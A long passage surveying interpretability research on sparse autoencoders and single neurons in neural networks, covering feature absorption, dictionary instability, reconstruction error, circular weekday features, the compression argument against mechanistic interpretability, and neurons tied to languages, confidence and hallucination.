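Large dictionaries have a different problem, which is that some of their features resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, suggesting that they had combined them. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as directions at right angles, and both have a value of 1. A dictionary with separate entries needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single entry for "blue square" points halfway between the two directions and needs only one activation of √2, or about 1.41. It rebuilds the input just as well with a smaller penalty. With ten colours and ten shapes,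 twenty features could describe every combination, but the penalty favours learning a hundred if the dictionary has room.

To see whether such combinations occur in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

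These simpler directions explained only 55% of the variation among the originals. "Einstein" may therefore contain something that its parts don't capture, and the network may well use it as a single feature. But the experiment undermines the idea that a bigger dictionary brings researchers closer to indivisible units. Leask and colleagues add that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

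### Features absorbed by others

The preference for fewer activations can also leave a feature with unexpected gaps. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with four made-up features at right angles to each other and a dictionary with exactly four entries. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, while keeping feature 0 in 25% of inputs and feature 1 in 5%.

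The entry for feature 1 then came to represent both features, and the entry for feature 0 did not activate when feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it should have detected. The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square. This failure is especially informative because the example has no superposition and the dictionary had the right number of entries.

The same thing happens in real models. One learned feature in Gemma 2 seems to detect tokens that start with S, but it doesn't respond to "short". A feature for the word "short" responds instead, and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter and ablated the active features one at a time. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect, but ablating only the part of its direction without the "starts with S" component did almost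 nothing. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, but someone monitoring the S feature would have missed it.

Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing a dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. None of the dictionaries detected first letters as well as a linear probe. Absorption makes it risky to treat an inactive feature as evidence that a property is absent, and the examples that activate a feature most strongly won't reveal the cases it misses.

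### Dictionaries that differ between runs

If training an autoencoder finds units the network already has, two runs on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other and counted the pair as shared if its two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder directions did too.

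Dictionaries of about 33,000 features for a Pythia model with 160 million weights shared 42% of their features, while dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a Llama model with 8 billion weights shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, the opposite of what the "true features" conjecture would suggest. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

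Many of these unmatched features weren't noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted very accurately where it would be active. A researcher who trained a single dictionary might find this feature or miss it, depending on the starting weights.

The amount of overlap depends on the method. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than the newer TopK design, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found over 90% overlap. Bricken and colleagues also found many similar features in two separately trained transformers. Their typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Some learned features are therefore reproducible, but a readable label isn't enough to identify them.

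Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) address this problem in the most detail in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than 30%, though the model and dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never.

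The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their labels more often described word fragments. Masking unstable features also worsened the reconstruction much less than masking stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were masked.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. The runs seem to have described that region with different sets of directions, much as two people can describe the same sheet of paper with differently angled axes. This makes the instability less worrying, but it also partly answers the original question, because the individual directions in such a region are set by the autoencoder even though the region itself comes from the network.

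### What the dictionaries leave out

No dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly. The missing part might consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would include. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the reconstruction error, x − x̂, in hundreds of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

The error was surprisingly regular. A fixed linear formula could predict about half of it from the original activations, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. Another linear formula could often predict over 90% of the variation in the error's size. When a small dictionary rebuilt a token badly, a larger one usually did too.

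Engels and colleagues also examined the part of the error that the linear formula couldn't predict. In the middle layers, this part stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, if the number of active features was held fixed. They expect this to continue in larger dictionaries. New autoencoders trained on this part alone gave worse reconstructions and less readable features than those trained on the predictable part. The unpredictable part also causes a proportional share of the damage when reconstructed activations replace the originals.

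These findings suggest that adding more features of the same kind won't remove all of the error, but they don't show what the remaining error consists of. It could be information that many directions carry at once, or structure that isn't made up of separate directions. Some of it could also come from the encoder failing to choose the right features.

### How researchers defend the method

Few of the critics recommend giving up sparse autoencoders. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task, without expecting any one to be correct. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, researchers can still learn something about the network from the units without claiming that the units belong to it.

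The Base64 features distinguish strings that encode text from those that don't, and nobody would have trained a probe for that distinction because nobody had thought to look for it. A position paper cited in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends in its title that researchers use sparse autoencoders to "discover unknowns". A gap in a feature matters less for this purpose, because researchers can test the idea the feature suggests by other means.

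Gerasimov and colleagues list proposals to fix the method by combining several runs, tying the directions to typical examples in the data, ranking the features by importance, and training on text that the model itself has written. Their own version pooled features from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This improves reproducibility, but reproducible features can still have gaps. Training on Chanin and colleagues' toy example would probably produce the same flaw in every run, because the flaw reduces the loss.

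In 2026, sparse autoencoders are still a central tool of interpretability research, but researchers disagree about how to judge them. Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also receive plausible labels, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether the method beats random baselines. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, from October, reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among the learned features, problems that dictionaries were supposed to solve.

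### A long list of readable units

Even a perfect dictionary would contain many features, but only a few would be active at once. Barlow proposed this arrangement for the brain. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features are active on a typical token, or less than one in 100,000. Someone who wants to know what the model represented at one token therefore has a manageable list to read.

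A person who spent one minute on each of the dictionary's roughly 11.7 million live features would need almost 100 working years. That would cover only one point, halfway through the model. AI systems can write the labels, but checking them thoroughly is also expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that using a large language model to predict the activations of 100,000 features from their labels would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens. Prices have changed since then, but the work still grows with the number of features.

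A smaller dictionary is easier to read but leaves more out, and enlarging it brings diminishing returns. Among the dictionaries Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2, the largest had 128 times as many features as the smallest, but its reconstruction error was only 58% lower. The number of active features per token stayed between 35 and 44.

Cunningham and colleagues hope that each of a model's behaviours depends on only a few learned features. That could be true even though the full list contains millions of features. But the dictionary for the one-layer model needs seven usable features for every neuron, so it makes the parts easier to read by increasing their number.

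## The view that much of the computation has no short readable description

Cammarata and the researchers who train dictionaries disagree about which parts of a network to read, but both expect readable parts to explain most of what it does. Some sceptics doubt this because they think the units people find easiest to read may have little effect on what the network does. Others accept that readable units exist but doubt that anyone could combine them into an account short enough to understand.

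### Removing units from image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, cited the sentiment neuron among several well-known selective units and asked whether networks depend on such units. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They set units to zero one after another in random order and recorded how accuracy fell.

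Morcos and colleagues first compared networks that memorise with networks that learn general patterns. If the labels are shuffled, so that a dog may be labelled "ship", a network can only get those images right by memorising them. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as the researchers removed units. They suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly removed unit is more likely to be one the network needs. Adding random noise to all the units had a similar effect, so the result doesn't depend on removing single neurons.

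They then trained 200 networks of the same design on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the size of the training steps. The five networks that did best on new images lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues conclude that networks that generalise well depend less on any single direction.

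This doesn't show that the units in those networks are unreadable, because a network that kept five copies of every readable neuron would also perform well after losing a few. Morcos and colleagues mention this kind of copying when they discuss dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off.

Their other experiment bears more directly on readable units. For each unit they compared its average activation on its favourite class, μ_max, with its average on all the other classes, μ_rest:

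selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that is active only for cats has a selectivity of 1, one with no preference scores 0, and one that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. If a network relied mostly on selective units, removing them should do the most damage. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them may give a misleading picture of how a network works.

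However, a unit can be readable without being selective for a class. A curve detector responds to wheels, bowls and snakes, so it would score close to 0. Cammarata's pose neurons, which respond to a dog and a car in the same pose, would too. Early layers contain many detectors for such general patterns, so important units there could be readable even if the correlation is negative. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not features.

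They also measured damage over all classes together. If one unit carried everything a network used to recognise one of ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes, removing it would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, mention a study from the same year that looked at particular object classes and stressed how much single units contribute to recognising them.

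### Properties in few neurons and in many

Dalvi and colleagues asked the same kind of question about language. They recorded the hidden values at each word in translation models and an LSTM language model, and trained linear probes on those values to predict grammatical and semantic labels. They combined the L1 and L2 penalties in the probes to find groups of neurons as well as single ones, and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe.

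Determiners such as "the" and conjunctions such as "but" relied on few neurons, while verbs and names of locations relied on many. The probes were only modestly informative, though. On English parts of speech, the probe on the translation model was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 91.6% for giving each word its most frequent label.

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to four larger models. For each task, the study looked for a small set of top-ranked neurons on which a retrained probe scored within about half a percentage point of a probe on the whole network.

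| Neurons needed | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Word meaning | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Division into phrases | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| Role in sentence structure | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

The contrast is clearer in another test, where they trained a probe on all of BERT's neurons and then zeroed all but a fifth of them. For parts of speech, accuracy was 90% with the top-ranked fifth and 28% with a random fifth. For sentence structure, the figures were 75% and 71%, as we would expect if that information is spread widely and redundantly.

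The exact counts shouldn't be taken too seriously. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of two percentage points instead of half a point, BERT needed only 698 neurons for sentence structure. That task also has many more labels than the others, so a probe may need extra neurons just to tell the labels apart.

A more important limitation is that the "neurons" in these results include the outputs of whole transformer layers. These are coordinates of the residual stream, and the architecture gives little reason to expect individual coordinates to be readable. A property spread over 1,500 coordinates could still lie along a few readable directions or come from a few MLP neurons. The results are therefore evidence against reading coordinates one at a time, but they don't show that the information has no readable form.

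### Features that need more than one dimension

Some structure doesn't fit on a single direction. A direction gives one number, which works well for sentiment because sentiment runs from negative to positive. But the days of the week form a loop, and a straight line can't place every day next to both the day before it and the day after it.

A circle does. Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees and each day is a seventh of a turn, or about 51 degrees, further round. The two coordinates of a day at angle θ are x = cos θ and y = sin θ. Someone who read only x would get 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday. Moving forward two days means rotating the point by 103 degrees, which gives

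new x = −0.22x − 0.97y

so even the new x depends on both of the old coordinates.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, distinguish such cases from mere pairs of features. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or are never active together, as with dog breeds that each have their own direction. The circle can't be split in either way. Its coordinates aren't independent, because y has to be 0 whenever x is 1, and most days use both coordinates at once.

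Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features. A dictionary could describe a circle with two directions, but both would usually have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so the dictionary tends to learn many similar directions around the circle instead. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped similar directions and examined the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. Someone who labelled the dictionary's directions one at a time could easily have missed these circles.

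To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 questions about months, they got 125 and 143 right. The researchers then moved the starting day's point on the circle to another day's position, and replaced everything else at that token with its average. In early layers, this pushed the models towards the other day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole list of numbers at that token did. The position on the circle is therefore nearly enough to determine which starting day these models use.

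Having these circles doesn't mean that a model does the arithmetic by rotation. GPT-2 has them too but got only 8 of the 49 questions right, and research from 2026 found that a Llama model answers such questions using base-10 addition.

It is also unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret. They don't know whether few exist, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them.

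### Is the space between the days meaningful?

Researchers in 2026 often describe circles and other curved shapes in activations as manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) presents them as common in language models and reports that moving along them can change a model's output smoothly. Its examples include naming a colour from its numerical code and describing a temperature in words.

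The weekday circle seems to work differently. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved a model's activation around it at a constant speed. When they did this in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly between days. The change was smoother when they intervened near the output.

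Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that the model might represent between two days, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation a little towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

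The other candidate was uncertainty. For a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days rather than between them, and it moved closer to the centre as the sentence became less definite.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They caution that weekdays are a discrete concept, so colour might behave differently.

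Curved structure is a serious problem for describing a network as a list of labelled directions, because seven correct labels for the days of the week would leave out their order. It is much weaker evidence that the computation is unreadable. A structure that takes two dimensions can still have a short description, such as "one of seven days, arranged in calendar order, and closer to the centre when the text makes the day less certain".

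### The compression argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the most general case for scepticism, which doesn't depend on any particular experiment. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they argue that large models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and of weak connections between them. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists, for example, don't track every molecule in the atmosphere.

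Hendrycks and Hiscott then point to a conflict between detail and brevity. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph, less than a kilobyte, in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could presumably have been far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's similar remark from 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

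A summary could still cover the main patterns, but Hendrycks and Hiscott think it would lose the unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to deal with situations where no simple rule works, and these are often where something dangerous happens. They cite work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's behavior less well.

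Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has expressed a similar doubt. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, he said in a talk in October 2024 that, for "fundamental reasons", he doesn't expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although researchers may find interesting clues. The quotation doesn't include those reasons. He hopes instead for AI systems whose route to an answer can be broken down into interpretable parts.

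### Long explanations can have readable parts

The compression argument is mainly about the length of an explanation, and shows much less about whether the parts are readable. Consider the earlier example of a network with 3.8 million MLP neurons and a residual stream of 10,000 numbers. Each neuron has 10,000 incoming and 10,000 outgoing weights, which makes about 76 billion weights, or about 150 gigabytes at two bytes each. Suppose Cammarata is completely right, and someone writes an accurate 15-word sentence about each of the 7.6 million neuron poles. Every part of this network would then be readable, but there would still be no explanation that fits in a paragraph. The sentences would total about 114 million words. They would take up roughly 200 times less storage than the weights, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need 7,600 hours, or nearly four working years, to read them.

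Some of a model's size may also come from storing facts that are easy to read but hard to compress. For example, no short rule generates the capitals of all the world's countries, so a model that can name them has to store them in some form.

The comparison with the weather has a similar weakness. Meteorologists can ignore single molecules because one molecule of oxygen behaves much the same as another, but each neuron has its own weights. Meteorologists also explain the weather with readable quantities such as pressure and temperature. The analogy therefore supports looking for larger units, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. They favour representation engineering, a method Hendrycks has worked on, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. These patterns are close to what other researchers call directions, so their proposal also depends on some readable units.

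Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when a score is above zero. Twenty units each add 0.05 to the score, and 12,000 others each subtract 0.0001. The twenty add up to 1 and the others to −1.2, so the model outputs "no". An explanation that listed only the twenty largest contributions would predict "yes", even if it described each of them correctly. On most inputs the small contributions might cancel out and the short explanation would work. It would fail only when they happened to have the same sign.

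In this example all 12,020 units could be readable. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention that concepts can combine nonlinearly. The effect of one unit may then depend on which others are active, so a complete list of separate contributions might not exist.

### How the other two views can reply

Goodfire, in *on optimism for interpretability*, points to the interpretable circuits and meaningful patterns that researchers have already found. These findings show that networks contain some readable parts, which few sceptics deny. It is harder to say how much of the computation the findings cover.

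Cammarata can reply that an explanation doesn't have to fit in one person's head. If AI agents describe the neurons, as he expects, people could look up the parts they need, as they do with a large computer program. Some unusual cases may also have simple causes. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's technology chief Dan Balsam, describes models that were asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive because everyone else has had eight. They consistently said yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to a neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Increasing the activation corrected the answer, reportedly without side effects. A summary of the model would probably leave out an odd case like this, but it is a single success, and Goodfire chose the example.

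Researchers who favour directions can reply that only a small part of a model matters for any one output. Balsam says this is true of all models. If so, a complete catalogue could be enormous while the explanation of one answer stayed short. He also accepts that many features need several dimensions. Goodfire's tool for such features, the block-sparse featurizer, resembles a sparse autoencoder but gives each feature a short list of numbers instead of a single number. In an image model, a single rabbit feature can then have the ears in one region and the face in another.

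Balsam thinks the change also helps with steering. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Friday is only 0.22 radii from the centre of the weekday circle. Nothing there corresponds to a day, which may be why strong steering often produces nonsense. He recommends steering along the curve instead, but Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that, for weekdays, much of the curve is empty too.

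Neither reply fully addresses the 12,000 small contributions. A sparse description has to leave most of them out, and such contributions could make up some of the unexplained error in dictionaries. Researchers could test how much this matters by using short explanations to predict a model's answers on ordinary and unusual inputs. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, the predictions should be much worse on the unusual inputs, even when every unit is labeled accurately.

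## Which properties get a neuron of their own

All three views allow for some neurons that cleanly track one property, but they differ on how common such neurons are. A list of examples can't settle that unless it also reports how much searching it took to find them.

Researchers reported such neurons well before the sentiment neuron. In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network on 10 million unlabelled stills from YouTube videos, then checked which neuron best separated faces from other images. The best one was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". They found a cat neuron in the same way.

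In 2015, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues studied LSTMs trained on *War and Peace* and on the source code of Linux. They coloured each character according to a cell's value and read the results. One cell was active inside quotation marks. Another changed steadily along each line, which helps predict where the line will break. Karpathy estimated that about 5% of the cells were readable. Sajjad and colleagues classify this work as manual inspection that did not test whether the network uses the cells. They add that people who inspect neurons by eye often shortlist them first, for example by dropping those that are never active.

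In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues described neurons in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions, that each respond to one person or idea in several forms. The best-known one responds to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and the written word "spider". This fits CLIP's training, because a photograph and a drawing of Spider-Man often have similar captions.

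These studies show that readable neurons turn up in very different networks, but they say much less about how many properties have one.

### Sparse probing

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched more systematically. They looked for over 100 properties in ten categories, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people, in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used sparse probes, which can rely on at most k neurons. With k = 1, a probe uses only the best single neuron, and raising k shows how much other neurons add.

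Finding the best group is hard because a layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 167 billion groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the property. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best group among those. For larger k, they repeatedly trained a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights. Like the L1 penalty, this method can miss a neuron that would have worked as well as the one it selects.

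The clearest single neurons tracked the kind of text the model was processing. One responded to French, another to the programming language Go, and a third to US patent documents. Gurnee and colleagues checked the activations token by token to make sure, for example, that the French neuron didn't respond only to French nouns. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code.

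Ablation supported these labels. Setting one of the neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting that kind of text and barely affected its predictions on other text. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, removing a single neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8% on average. In the largest, with about 524,000, the increase was only 0.2%. The effect was about 40 times smaller in a model with about 44 times as many neurons, though two models aren't enough to establish a rule. A neuron in a large model can therefore fit its label and still contribute very little to the model's predictions on that text.

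The search for compound words went differently. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to one of 21 phrases, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many other, apparently unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

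The models can still recognise these phrases by combining neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security", and every other phrase activates only one of them. Their sum is then 3 for "social security" and 1 for any other phrase. This works because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so activations from different wrong phrases are never added together. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose sum separated "social security" from everything else nearly perfectly.

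Superposition, unlike recursive generalization, predicts that unrelated phrases will share neurons if they can't occur at the same token. So the compound-word neurons are some of the better evidence against Cammarata's view, unless someone finds a connection between the phrases. Most of this evidence comes from the early layers of fairly small models.

### The same neurons in another training run

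A neuron that appears in only one network could be an accident of its random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore compared five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through all five. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four. A search this large would find some correlation by chance, so they repeated it after randomly rotating the other models' layers and subtracted the correlations they got. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5.

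In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in a small Pythia model.

Universal neurons were usually easy to read. The most common type responded to one particular word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded to the letter itself and more weakly to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to a comma in the previous token, a token's position in the text, grammatical properties such as negation, or topics such as medicine and places in Canada.

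A neuron can be readable without having a close counterpart in another network. This weakens the argument of Gurnee and colleagues, who take the low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most behaviour. Suppose one model has a neuron that is on for the 2% of tokens that concern cars, while another model divides those tokens equally among neurons for four kinds of car. All five neurons are readable, but the correlation between the first and any of the others is just under 0.5, so none would count as universal, even before subtracting the baseline. If networks differ mainly in how finely they divide categories, the test will miss many readable neurons.

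*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased prediction error, so they contribute to the models' predictions.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons can be understood only by their effect on the output. The comparison of GPT-2 models found one such neuron near the end of the medium-sized model. It had very large weights but hardly any direct effect on any token's score. This was odd because training penalises large weights, so a neuron that did nothing shouldn't have kept them.

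The explanation involves a rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size just before the model scores the possible next tokens. If a neuron adds a large amount in a direction that the output matrix ignores, it doesn't favour any token, but it makes the stream larger, so the rescaling shrinks everything else. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If the neuron doubles the size of the stream, the scores fall to 2 and 1 and the probability falls to 73%. The neuron therefore lowers the model's confidence without changing which token ranks first.

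Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested this explanation on six such neurons and 100 random ones in the small GPT-2. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the rescaling change as usual and once keeping it fixed. Fixing the rescaling made no significant difference for the random neurons but a large one for the six confidence neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect. They also found that the model's output matrix almost completely ignores about a dozen directions, and that the confidence neurons write almost entirely to them.

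Similar neurons appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. When a text repeats an earlier passage, these neurons make the model less certain that the repetition will continue, so its prediction is less wrong if the repetition stops.

The evidence for these neurons is stronger than for most others in language models because it includes a mechanism, a comparison with random neurons, and results from several model families. These neurons also don't fit the usual approach of asking which text property activates a neuron. Researchers found them by looking for unusual weights.

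### Programming languages and hallucinations

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) searched larger models for small groups of neurons specific to one of five programming languages. They scored each neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by how strongly a small change in that activation would affect the model's prediction error. A neuron counted as specific if its score for one language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. They then set the activations of each group to zero and measured how many programming problems the model could still solve in three attempts. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including the effect of removing the same number of random neurons.

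| Neurons removed | Language tested | Solved before (%) | Chosen neurons removed (%) | Random neurons removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 for Go | Go | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| 315 for Go | Python | 46.3 | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| 2,290 for C++ | C++ | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| 4,656 for Python | Python | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| 4,656 for Python | JavaScript | 40.9 | 9.2 | 37.2 |

Go is the most convincing case of a programming language with its own neurons. Removing 315 neurons, about 0.02% of the total, nearly eliminated the model's ability to write Go and hardly affected Python. The "Python" group is misnamed, because removing it hurt JavaScript almost as much as Python. In the larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing 9,400 Python neurons lowered the Python score from 76.8% to 43.9%, but removing as many random neurons lowered it to 54.9%, so much of the drop may not be specific to the Python neurons.

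Yin and colleagues also tested an older method, which selects neurons by how often they activate in each language. Removing the 1,994 "JavaScript neurons" it found in Llama made the model better at JavaScript. A group of neurons can therefore respond mainly to one language without being necessary for it.

A more ambitious claim is that a few neurons can predict hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had six models answer trivia questions ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. An L1 probe needed fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons to predict false answers. In Gemma 3 4B, about 35 of the 348,160 neurons detected false answers with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. The chosen neurons usually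 beat random ones on other kinds of questions too, though in Llama-3.1-8B they did worse than random ones on questions about things that don't exist.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, give in to a user's objection or follow a harmful instruction. The researchers conclude that the neurons represent a tendency to comply with requests even when doing so conflicts with the truth.

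Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search with stricter labels in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma. The neurons again predicted false answers, but it was much less clear that they were special. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe hadn't selected. Training the probe on resampled data gave partly different neurons each time. With an L2 penalty instead, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons. No neuron appeared in the results for all three sets.

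Removing the neurons also had only a small effect, lowering Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. The difference is statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues regard it as confirming a causal effect. However, removing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, which is more than half of the same drop. The drop is also hard to interpret. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so removing hallucination neurons could lower accuracy, rather than raise it, if the model guessed less often.

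Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six subjects, including law, finance and computer code. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a false answer gets a higher score than a correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes scored 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.563 on a different one. Cavus and colleagues got better transfer in some cases, such as a score of 0.868 from trivia to biomedical questions. Even so, hallucination looks more like several different failures than a single property with its own neurons.

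### What favours a dedicated neuron

Usefulness at most steps has more support than frequency or discreteness as an explanation of why a property gets its own neuron. Knowing that a text is in French helps predict nearly every token, and so does knowing the sentiment of a review. But a property doesn't have to be useful at most steps, since some networks have neurons for single letters. Being discrete doesn't seem to matter much. Sentiment, position and confidence all vary by degree, and each has at least one well-documented neuron.

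Whether a property gets its own neuron may depend more on how often it occurs together with other properties than on how often it occurs. French text can be a recipe, a letter or a legal contract, so a neuron shared between "French" and one of these would often give a misleading reading. Two-word phrases exclude one another, so they can share neurons safely. This fits the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which kept features separate if they often occurred together. Single words are an exception, because they also exclude one another, yet neurons for single words were the most common universal type, and some words had several near-duplicate neurons. Perhaps common words matter enough to justify the extra neurons.

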